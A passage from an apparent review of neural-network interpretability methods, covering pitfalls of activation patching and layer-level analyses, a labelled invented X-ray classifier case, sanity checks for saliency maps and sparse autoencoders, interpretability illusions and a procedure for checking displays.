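For example, a component with an own contribution of 1 and $\gamma = -3$ contributes −2 in the intact model. If an ablation removes the signal, so that $\lambda = 0$, it contributes +1. The contribution rises only because the signal that the component opposed is gone, although the rise looks like compensation for the ablation.

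Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true and false statements in four models. They fitted a line for each component at three signal strengths, then used it to predict the component's contributions at two intermediate strengths. The median error was 9% of the component's range. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. These proportions may not apply more widely, because the researchers selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The straight line fails once the signal is more than fully reversed, as it is under zero ablation in the table above.

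### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can also mislead by creating activations the network would never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose normal activations lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside that range at a distance of 1.41. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it could activate a pathway that normal inputs never use, and the output might still seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

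Grant and colleagues found that three common techniques, including reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder, produced unnatural activations. All three build new vectors, whereas the Colosseum patch inserts a whole vector that the model produced. The inserted vector is still in an unusual context, because the three tokens before "um" belong to "Colosseum".

The measured effect also depends on how researchers alter the prompt. Some add random noise to the subject's embeddings instead of substituting a similar name. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effects of patching feedforward blocks peaked clearly around layer 16, but with substituted names the peak was a fifth to a half as high and hardly stood out. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and recommend substitution.

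*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a check for such problems in Gemma 3. The interventions shifted activations by similar amounts at the token position under study and at the next one, but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. This makes it unlikely that just any disturbance would have changed the stated confidence. It is weaker evidence about the position under study, because the model may rely more on that position, so damage there would have a larger effect.

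### Sweeps and joint patches

Each patching result applies to only one layer, position and pair of prompts, so researchers patch many combinations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that every layer and position needs its own run. The Colosseum prompt has ten tokens and the model has 80 layers, so a full sweep takes 800 patched runs for one pair of prompts and 80,000 for a hundred pairs.

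Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the whole residual stream and then moving on to smaller parts, such as attention heads, where the effects are large. Attribution patching is a faster option that estimates the effects from gradients. It multiplies the difference between the source and target activations by the gradient in the target run, so one backward pass covers every site. Like other methods that use plain gradients, it can miss an effect where the output is locally flat.

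Some studies save time by varying only the layer they patch and keeping the position fixed. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) investigates why telling a model not to use a word can backfire. It patches each layer separately at one position for 250 prompts, chosen to include both failures and successes. It also checks that a run with no patch reproduces the original probability exactly, which would catch some programming errors.

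The prompt pairs determine what a sweep can find. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" helps locate information about the landmark, while replacing "city of" with "country of" helps locate what determines the kind of answer. A sweep with either pair would miss components that do the same thing for both prompts in the pair.

Even a complete sweep can miss effects that need several changes at once. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) acknowledges that its single-layer patches may have failed on one model where a patch across several layers would have worked. Two components can also interact. If patching either one alone raises a score by 1, patching both might raise it by 2 or by 3, and the single patches can't show which.

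*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) tested for such an interaction in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". One attention head helps to copy the right name, and an earlier head influences it. Changing the earlier head altered the later one's measured effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. In this case, the effect of a single patch would have been a good guide to what happens when both heads change. Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

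## How do layer-level findings differ from what the tools display?

PatchLens displays a grid of logit-lens words and lets the user patch an activation on the same screen, but the grid and the patch support different conclusions. Lincroft and colleagues call the logit lens observational, because it reads an activation without changing it, and call patching interventional. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also relies on an interactive viewer for much of its layer-level work, plotting the rank of chosen words at each layer and token. Many tools now run layer-level methods, so the software that produced a result is a poor guide to how far to trust it. Readers can judge a result better by how much of the network and how many inputs it covers, and by what kind of claim it supports.

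### Scope and type of claim

A description reports something about a network or its activations. A correlation links activations to something else, such as a label. A causal effect is the change in output when someone changes an input or an activation.

| Display or method | Part of the network | Inputs | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph diagram | Whole network | None | Description of the structure |
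| Metric curve or dashboard | Whole network | Many | Description of performance |
| Histogram of gradients | One layer | Many | Description |
| Matrix of activations | One layer | One, or groups | Description |
| Feature visualisation | One unit, channel or layer | Synthetic | Description of what excites it |
| t-SNE plot, CKA | One layer, or a pair | Many | Description of how inputs are arranged |
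| Probe | One layer | Many, with labels | Correlation |
| Logit lens | One layer and token | One | Description |
| Jacobian lens | One layer and token | One, using an average over many texts | Typical effect on later words, not the effect in this text |
| Input heatmap | Whole network | One | Calculated contribution, which depends on a rule or baseline |
| Attribution graph | All layers | One | Causal hypothesis, to test on the original model |
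| Edited input | Whole network | One or many | Causal effect of the edit |
| Ablation or patching | Usually one site in one layer | One or many | Causal effect of the replacement |

No row is best for every purpose. A dashboard may cover 10,000 inputs without explaining any of them, while a single patch measures a causal effect for only one pair of prompts. Researchers can broaden the patching result by repeating the patch on other pairs, but adding more inputs to a dashboard doesn't turn its descriptions into evidence of a cause.

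The table also shows that causal evidence doesn't require access to a layer. Someone who knows nothing about activations can cover part of a photograph and run the network again to test whether that part affects the output.

### A constructed case: the X-ray classifier

The following case and its numbers are invented. A network looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and its builders trained it on images from hospitals A and B. On new images from those two hospitals, its accuracy is 0.92. At hospital C, which supplied no training images, it is 0.70. The team has four findings:

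- A dashboard shows the gap between the known hospitals and the new one.
- A heatmap for one X-ray marks a corner of the image.
- A probe on layer 8 can tell whether an image came from A or B with an accuracy of 0.98.
- Removing the probe's direction from layer 8 lowers accuracy at A and B to 0.84 and leaves it at 0.70 at C.

The dashboard shows that there is a problem. If the figure for C comes from 400 images, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.66 to 0.74, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The cause could still be a different scanner, different patients or doctors who apply the label "pneumonia" differently. Managers at C can stop relying on the classifier for now without knowing which it is.

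The heatmap suggests that the network may be responding to a tag, since hospitals often put one in the corner of an X-ray. A radiologist would know that the tag has no medical meaning. But the heatmap covers one image and can't show whether the network responds to the tag or to something else in that corner. Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which users assumed that highlighted regions had caused a prediction when the model didn't rely on them. The radiologist could check by covering the corner in a few hundred X-rays and counting how many predictions change.

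If A and B supplied similar numbers of images, the probe shows that layer 8 contains information about which hospital an image came from. If 95% came from A, a probe could score 0.95 by always guessing A. The builders should also train a probe on the raw pixels. If that works equally well, layer 8 may just have kept an obvious difference between two scanners. The probe doesn't confirm the heatmap either, because the hospital might be recognisable from the brightness of the whole image. The finding justifies running an experiment, but not yet retraining the network.

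Removing the direction lowered accuracy at A and B by 0.08, so the network probably used something along it, provided that removing other directions of similar size lowers accuracy less. Knowing which hospital a patient came from would help the network predict pneumonia. For example, if 80% of A's patients in the data had pneumonia and 20% of B's did, a network could reach 0.80 accuracy by recognising the hospital and ignoring the lungs.

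The result at C is harder to interpret. The direction separates A from B, and C's images may all have similar values along it. Removing it would then shift them all by about the same amount and change few predictions. Removing it may also have made 20 of the 400 predictions correct and 20 others wrong, so the team should compare individual predictions as well as the totals.

The gap shrank from 0.22 to 0.14, but only because the classifier got worse at A and B. If the removal took out only the hospital shortcut, the shortcut accounts for 0.08 of the original gap, and the other 0.14 has some other cause. That assumption may well be wrong. The direction may also have carried medical information, in which case 0.84 underestimates what the classifier can do without the shortcut. The estimate would be too high if the layer held a second copy of the hospital information elsewhere.

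Nobody has shown that the tag is what reveals the hospital. To test this, the builders could swap the corners of images from A and B and see whether the probe's outputs and the diagnoses change. They could also retrain the network on data in which pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals, but they would need to test it at C again to see whether retraining had helped the patients there.

### Stages of processing

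The finding about layer 8 is most useful if a layer is a meaningful unit rather than just a convenient place to measure. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this by deleting individual layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and by swapping neighbouring ones. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Interfering with the first layer severely damaged performance, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one. Layers that can be swapped with little effect are probably not distinct steps that have to happen in a fixed order.

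Lad and colleagues looked at groups of layers and propose that language models work in four stages. Early layers join tokens into words and names, and attend disproportionately to nearby tokens. The next group builds up features of the text. Probes improve quickly there, but the logit lens's output is still far from the final prediction. From about halfway, the model turns these features into candidates for the next token, using many neurons that raise the probabilities of particular tokens. These neurons are most common about 85% of the way through. In the last few layers, neurons that lower probabilities outnumber them.

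Lad and colleagues call this a hypothesis and warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap and that some kinds of token may behave differently. Their measurements are averages over many tokens, so it is reasonable to guess that layer 8 of a model is in the feature-building stage, but the averages don't show what layer 8 did with a particular name.

### Informative middle layers

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared the layers of several models by using each layer's activations as embeddings in 32 tasks, such as classifying texts or grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average gains ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that middle layers have discarded superficial detail, while the last layer can be too specialised to the model's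 original training task.

An earlier layer could beat the last layer in "nearly every task" by chance. If a model had 24 equally good layers whose scores differed only by chance, one of the first 23 would score highest in 96% of tasks. The size of the larger gains is better evidence of a real advantage, as is the middle layers' strong average performance across all 32 tasks in three different types of model.

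These results are useful to someone who wants embeddings for a search engine and has labelled examples for choosing a layer. They don't show that the model depends more on its middle layers. A layer can be good for sorting texts by topic even if the model makes little use of the topic when predicting the next word.

### Depth and difficulty

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied what each layer contributes to the model's computation. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and usually with ten maths problems. They divided the length of each layer's addition to the residual stream by the length of the stream. This ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers.

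A falling ratio alone doesn't mean that later layers do less. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. After 16 layers the stream has length $\sqrt{16} = 4$, so the next addition is a quarter as long as the stream. After 64 layers the stream has length 8, so the next addition is only an eighth as long. This effect produces a gradual decline, though, not a sudden drop.

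The stronger evidence comes from Csordás and colleagues, who skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' additions changed. The changes were large when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and small when it was in the second. When they skipped a second-half layer only for earlier tokens, later tokens were almost unaffected. Yet the late layers were about as important as the early ones for predicting the current token. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and doesn't produce intermediate results for other layers to use. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models trained on proteins.

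Csordás and colleagues also expected harder problems to need more layers, but found no sign of this with difficult maths problems or questions that require several steps. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this again with a more controlled task. Their models read short family stories and had to name a relationship, such as "grandson", that followed from a chain of 2 to 10 others. Each answer was a single token, which avoided the averaging over long answers in the earlier study. In some larger models, the right answer appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Patching showed that models generally used more layers to combine information from different tokens when the chain was longer. Curth and colleagues call the evidence for ordinary pretrained models limited, but it was clearer after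 they had trained models on the task. The earlier negative result may therefore depend partly on the problems and the measurements.

Similarity between layers is weaker evidence of wasted depth. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, combined the CKA scores for all pairs of layers into one number:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j} \text{CKA}_{i,j}}$$

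Here $L$ is the number of layers, and the sum compares every layer $i$ with every layer $j$. A layer compared with itself always scores 1. The result is $L$ if the layers have nothing in common and 1 if they are all alike. For models with at least seven billion weights, which had 32 to 64 layers, the result was between 1.15 and 2.30.

Gahtan and colleagues prove that this figure would be below 2 even if every layer added something completely unrelated to the rest, so a low figure doesn't by itself show that layers are wasted. The stream after layer 32 still contains everything that layers 1 to 30 added, so in this ideal case the CKA between layers 30 and 32 is $30/32 \approx 0.94$. Most of the models scored somewhat lower than the ideal case, largely because their layers' additions were correlated. This criticism doesn't affect the skipping experiments, which measured changes in what later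 layers did.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, provide evidence that neighbouring layers do depend on each other. If an earlier layer adds $g_i(h)$ to the stream $h$ and a later one adds $g_j$, their joint contribution is

$$g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

For example, suppose the stream starts as the single number 1. The earlier layer adds 2, and the later one adds $\max(0, h - 2)$, where $h$ is the stream's value when it reaches that layer. Without the earlier layer, the later one would add 0. With it, the stream is 3 and the later layer adds 1, so the joint contribution is 1, which studying either layer alone would not reveal.

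Kim and Lim extended the formula to groups of up to six neighbouring layers and subtracted each group's joint contribution from the stream in seven models. In all 35 combinations of model and group size, this harmed text prediction more than subtracting a random vector of the same length. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the three-layer contribution multiplied perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 809, compared with 2 for the random vector. In Amber-7B, removing the four-layer contribution multiplied perplexity by only 1.1, compared with 1.04 for the random vector. A random vector is also a weak control, because most random directions have little to do with anything the model represents.

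Kim and Lim also tested whether CKA can identify layers that a model can do without. In Amber-7B, removing the two neighbouring layers with the highest CKA similarity raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, whereas removing the pair with the lowest raised it only to 26.9. CKA was a much better guide in the other six models, but anyone shrinking a network should test how removing the layers affects it.

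Many layers may be small steps in a longer process. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) estimates that the depth-dependent part of a language model's loss is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so doubling the layers would roughly halve it. If so, dividing the process into more layers makes it more accurate, but no single layer has to correspond to a step that people would recognise.

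### Features that span several layers

Sparse autoencoders usually describe one layer at a time, so a feature that stays in the residual stream for ten layers may appear in ten separate lists. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a version that produces a single list for all layers:

$$f(x) = \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,a^{\ell}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

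where $a^\ell(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$. Each feature in $f$ has one activation for the whole model but a separate direction at each layer. In an 18-layer model, most features were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it. Some faded quickly, while many remained substantial across most or all layers. Their directions also changed with depth, so a researcher who looked for exactly the same direction ten layers later could wrongly conclude that the feature had gone.

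Lindsey and colleagues present this work as preliminary, and *fmxcoders* (2026) later reported that standard crosscoders largely fail to find such features. A feature's direction can be long at many layers, which means that the feature helps to reconstruct all of them. But according to *fmxcoders*, only one or two layers on average determine whether the feature is active.

The paper's own version hides random layers during training, which penalises features that depend on just one layer. In four models, it found 3 to 13 times as many features with a coherent meaning, as judged by a language model. A method designed to favour features that span layers can be expected to find more of them, but this one also reconstructed the activations with 25% to 50% less error, which would be surprising if those features were only a product of the training method.

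So for the X-ray classifier, the claim that layer 8 encodes the hospital may be true but incomplete. The same information could build up from layer 5 and persist until layer 11, in a slightly different direction in each layer. The builders would need to repeat the probing and removal at those layers too.

### Why layer 20 is not the same in every model

Layer 20 is a quarter of the way through Llama-3.1-70B and nearly two thirds of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The smallest GPT-2 has no layer 20. Models can also arrange the parts of a layer differently. In GPT-2, the feedforward block works on the result of the attention step, while Pythia runs the two in parallel.

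Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, looked for layers that correspond across models. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models and, for each text, listed the ten others with the most similar activations at each layer. For one article about ice climbing, the lists from layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven texts. Two random lists would share about 0.05 texts on average. The list from layer 30 of the Llama model contained ten completely different texts, six of which were also in the list from layer 40 of the Gemma model.

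In every pair of models compared, layers at similar relative depths tended to group texts in similar ways. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-weight one, and these maps also worked best between layers at the same relative depth.

Relative depth is only a rough guide to which layers match. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so its layer 20 is 48% of the way through, while the matching layer 10 in Llama is at 31%. Similar neighbours also don't prove that two layers do the same thing. Many of the texts that both models grouped with the climbing article ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, which may be the only shared feature that both layers detected.

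Even well-matched layers in different models use different coordinates, and often different numbers of them, so a direction found in one model can't simply be copied into another. The Colosseum experiment, for example, patched layer 20 of Llama-3.1-70B. Someone repeating it in Llama-3.1-8B could start around layer 8, but they would have to take the "Tower" activation from the smaller model and try the neighbouring layers as well.

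## How can a reader tell whether a picture misleads?

Plots made with t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, and Geirhos and colleagues could make a unit's feature visualisation show the Mona Lisa. Readers need to know the faults of each method to watch for them. Researchers can also check almost any display by applying the method to a network that has learned nothing, applying it to different data, or testing whether people who have seen the display can predict what the network will do.

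### Heatmaps of random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether changing a network changes its heatmaps. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, working back from the output until the whole network was random. After each stage, they made new heatmaps for the same photographs. A random network can't recognise a bird, so a heatmap that explains how the trained network recognised one should change.

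Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when parts of the network were made random. Guided backpropagation failed the test because its pictures stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM to get finer detail, failed too. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, produces strikingly similar pictures.

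With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird was still visible after several stages, although the signs of the attributions were soon unrelated to the original ones. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. Take four pixels with values (0, 0, 0.9, 0.8) and a black baseline. If the trained network's average gradients are (0.5, −0.3, 0.4, 0.2), the attributions are (0, 0, 0.36, 0.16). With random gradients of (−0.6, 0.2, −0.3, 0.5), they are (0, 0, −0.27, 0.40). A heatmap that ignores signs colours only the last two pixels in both cases.

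In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Integrated gradients still showed the shape of a handwritten digit, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a picture for a real explanation.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images affected the result. In a picture of a single digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so correct heatmaps for a trained network and a random one may look alike. To make the correct heatmaps differ, they combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for a network trained on these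 images, but both photographs for a random network. The evidence is mostly example heatmaps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. The test rewards heatmaps that change, so a program that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would get an excellent score. Gradient heatmaps are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well.

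Binder and his colleagues also show that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In networks that add each layer's input to its output, randomising one layer may hardly change the class scores. They also covered parts of images and measured how the predictions changed. On this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, whereas the randomisation test ranked them the other way round. Binder helped to invent LRP, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but other researchers can check the argument about the lower layers.

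That argument doesn't explain why guided backpropagation gave the same picture after every layer had been randomised. Yona and Greenfeld's argument might, since the photographs mostly showed one central object. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that methods differed. On images, every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights.

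*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for a practical task. Binder and colleagues' examples suggest that even "necessary" is too strong when only some layers are random. The checks are most informative when the whole network is random and the picture contains at least two objects.

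### Features from random transformers

Randomisation has also exposed a problem with the labels on sparse autoencoder features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a label based on example passages, then had to judge from the label alone which highlighted tokens activated the feature.

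In the largest model, labels for the random copy scored about as well as labels for the trained one, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to nearly chance only when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model new random vectors in place of its embeddings, so that a word never had the same vector twice. This suggests that labels for the random copy scored well because a random network still turns every "Paris" into a similar vector, and a feature that responds only to the word "Paris" is easy to label correctly.

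To look for a difference that the scores had missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

where $q_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds only to "Paris" has $H = 0$. One that responds equally to "Paris", "Rome", "Cairo" and "Lima" has $H = 2$. In the trained models, features became more spread out in later layers. In the random ones, they tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models, only that a high average label score can't show that they have found something the model learned.

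Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They report that these partly random autoencoders matched fully trained ones on Gemma-2-2B, even when they used the features to edit facts, for example to move Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken there. The match is closest for one version, in which the feature directions started out random and could move only a limited distance during training:

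| Autoencoder | Variance reconstructed | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions stay near random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Directions completely random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |

(The two columns come from different types of autoencoder.)

"Near" is a loose description here, because the limit was a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. A direction can meet this limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with something it learned in training. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the limit leaves a lot of room for learning. The fully random version is the cleaner comparison. Training gave clearly better results, but the random version could still edit facts fairly well, so a successful edit is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

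Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. Three of four autoencoder types reconstructed about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly the most common ones. Nobody knows the true directions in real models, so an autoencoder could reconstruct their activations well and still miss most of the directions without anyone noticing.

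Other methods have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistics found brain regions that seemed to respond. In the paper's own example, a simple probe on the layers of the language model BERT, with random weights, could predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive. Researchers can use control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise, and a random network to measure how much it can read from the words alone, before the model has learned anything.

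### One unit in four text collections

A display can depend on what a network has learned and still give the wrong idea of it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single units in BERT's last layer. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World". In passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Researchers who each looked at only one of these collections could have confidently given the same unit different labels.

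To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four collections with about 625,000 sentences in total. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top sentences or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in:

- 80% of sets for single units
- 82% of sets for random directions
- 14% of sets of random sentences

Most worryingly, the top sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for BERT's own units. On average, each unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

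Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest out in any direction are often neighbours with something in common. Because the four collections occupy different regions, a different group of neighbours lies farthest out in each. Annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns. One recorded 16 patterns per ten sets and another fewer than six.

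Some directions seem to have a stable meaning, but most apparent meanings don't carry over from one collection of sentences to another. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a unit, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. In any single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce, because four independent coincidences would occur together in fewer than one in ten million pairs.

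The top passages on a Neuronpedia feature page come from a particular text collection. If a second collection gives a different pattern, the feature's label may be wrong, or it may be too narrow, like the label of the "plant" feature that also responded to factories.

### Predicting what activates a unit

A researcher can also measure how much people learn from a display by asking them to predict how the network responds to new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test for feature maps in Inception V1. Participants saw images that activated a feature map strongly and others that activated it weakly, then had to choose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The example images were either ordinary photographs or synthetic images made with Olah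 and colleagues' method.

| Examples shown | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Full set, 10 participants | 82% | 92% |
| One strongly activating image, 23 participants | 65% | 73% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and people who saw no examples did little better. The synthetic images were therefore informative, but the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, were more informative. Participants also answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts in neural networks did no better than lay people, which is encouraging for tools that show examples to newcomers.

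The example photographs came from the same collection as the test photographs, ImageNet, which gave them an advantage that might not carry over to other data. If people holding fish are common in ImageNet, participants could match anglers to anglers without knowing whether the feature map responds to the fish. Repeating the experiment with test photographs from another collection would show how much the shared source helped. The test photographs were also chosen for very high or very low activations, to make the task as easy as possible, so participants would probably be less accurate on typical photographs.

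Zimmermann and colleagues set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), meant to test whether people understand what causes a unit to activate. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and had to say which copy activated the unit more. In a large online experiment, people shown synthetic images were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% for people shown other displays, such as example photographs. People shown no display were right 60% of the time, probably because the copy that leaves the main object visible is a good guess for most units. The synthetic images improved accuracy by only about 8 percentage points over no display and had no clear advantage over simpler displays.

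These experiments can reveal that a picture is misleading even if nobody knows what made it misleading. For example, a participant who trusted the picture of a doughnut from Geirhos and colleagues' manipulated network would keep wrongly choosing doughnuts over feathers.

### Data scientists and over-trust

In real work, people rarely test their predictions. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 on how they used two popular tools, SHAP and InterpretML, to look for common problems in data and models. InterpretML includes a type of model whose effects can be graphed separately for each input feature. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much and used them for purposes they weren't designed for. Few could accurately describe what the displays showed. They had relevant training, so expertise alone doesn't prevent over-trust. However, the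 study covered tables of data and scores for input features, so its results may not apply to displays of a network's layers.

Later evidence is mixed. Lincroft and colleagues cite research on language models in which explanations led to appropriate trust in some studies and too much trust in others. Karny and colleagues' trait chart may have raised trust without improving understanding. The philosophy students in Lincroft and colleagues' workshop were more cautious. After using the logit lens, one doubted that it could support firm conclusions about the model's general behaviour, and another felt that it only pointed to interesting behaviour. Thirteen students are too few to show that newcomers are generally more careful than data scientists. These students were also working on their own questions and had a reason to doubt easy answers.

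### A checking procedure

Someone who wants to rely on a display can combine these tests in four steps.

| Step | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the method on a random network | The picture comes from the input or the method, not from anything the network learned | The picture depends on the network but describes it wrongly |
| Repeat it on a second dataset | The pattern belongs to one collection | Both datasets have the same gap or bias |
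| Write down a prediction before seeing the result | The interpretation is wrong, or too vague to be tested | The prediction is right for the wrong reason |
| Intervene on the network | The network contains the information but doesn't use it | A backup hides the effect, or the intervention creates an unnatural one |

The random baseline needs more than one random network, because a single one may be unusual. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of beating all 20 random networks in a set of 20. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test a low bar. It also suggests narrower baselines, such as randomising a single block of layers, which can show where in the network a result comes from.

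The second dataset is most useful if it can separate explanations that the first can't. For example, pictures of tench without anglers can help show whether a network responds to the fish or the angler, which more pictures of the two together can't do.

A prediction should be specific enough to be proved wrong. "This feature will respond to Lima and not to Peru" is easier to check than "this feature is about cities." Someone guessing between two options ten times has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right and a 1.1% chance of getting at least nine right, so a few successes prove little. A prediction can also succeed because of a mere correlation if the test examples come from the same source as the display.

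Interventions need a baseline too. The researcher should make changes of the same size in several random directions and check that they affect the output less. Even then, experts can disagree about what a successful intervention means. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that patching a single direction can change the output by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, which they called an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions that Makelov's group found in practice to how the group trained and evaluated its method.

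A network may also have several mechanisms that can each produce the same answer. Two researchers could then find different mechanisms, confirm them by intervention and publish explanations that seem to contradict each other. Testing more kinds of intervention can help to distinguish the mechanisms.

Readers of a published picture usually can't run these checks themselves, but they can see whether the researchers did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from them, because its purpose is to suggest hypotheses. The activation atlas that linked sharks to baseballs was useful for suggesting a hypothesis, and the atlas became evidence about the network once Carter and colleagues tested the link on real photographs.
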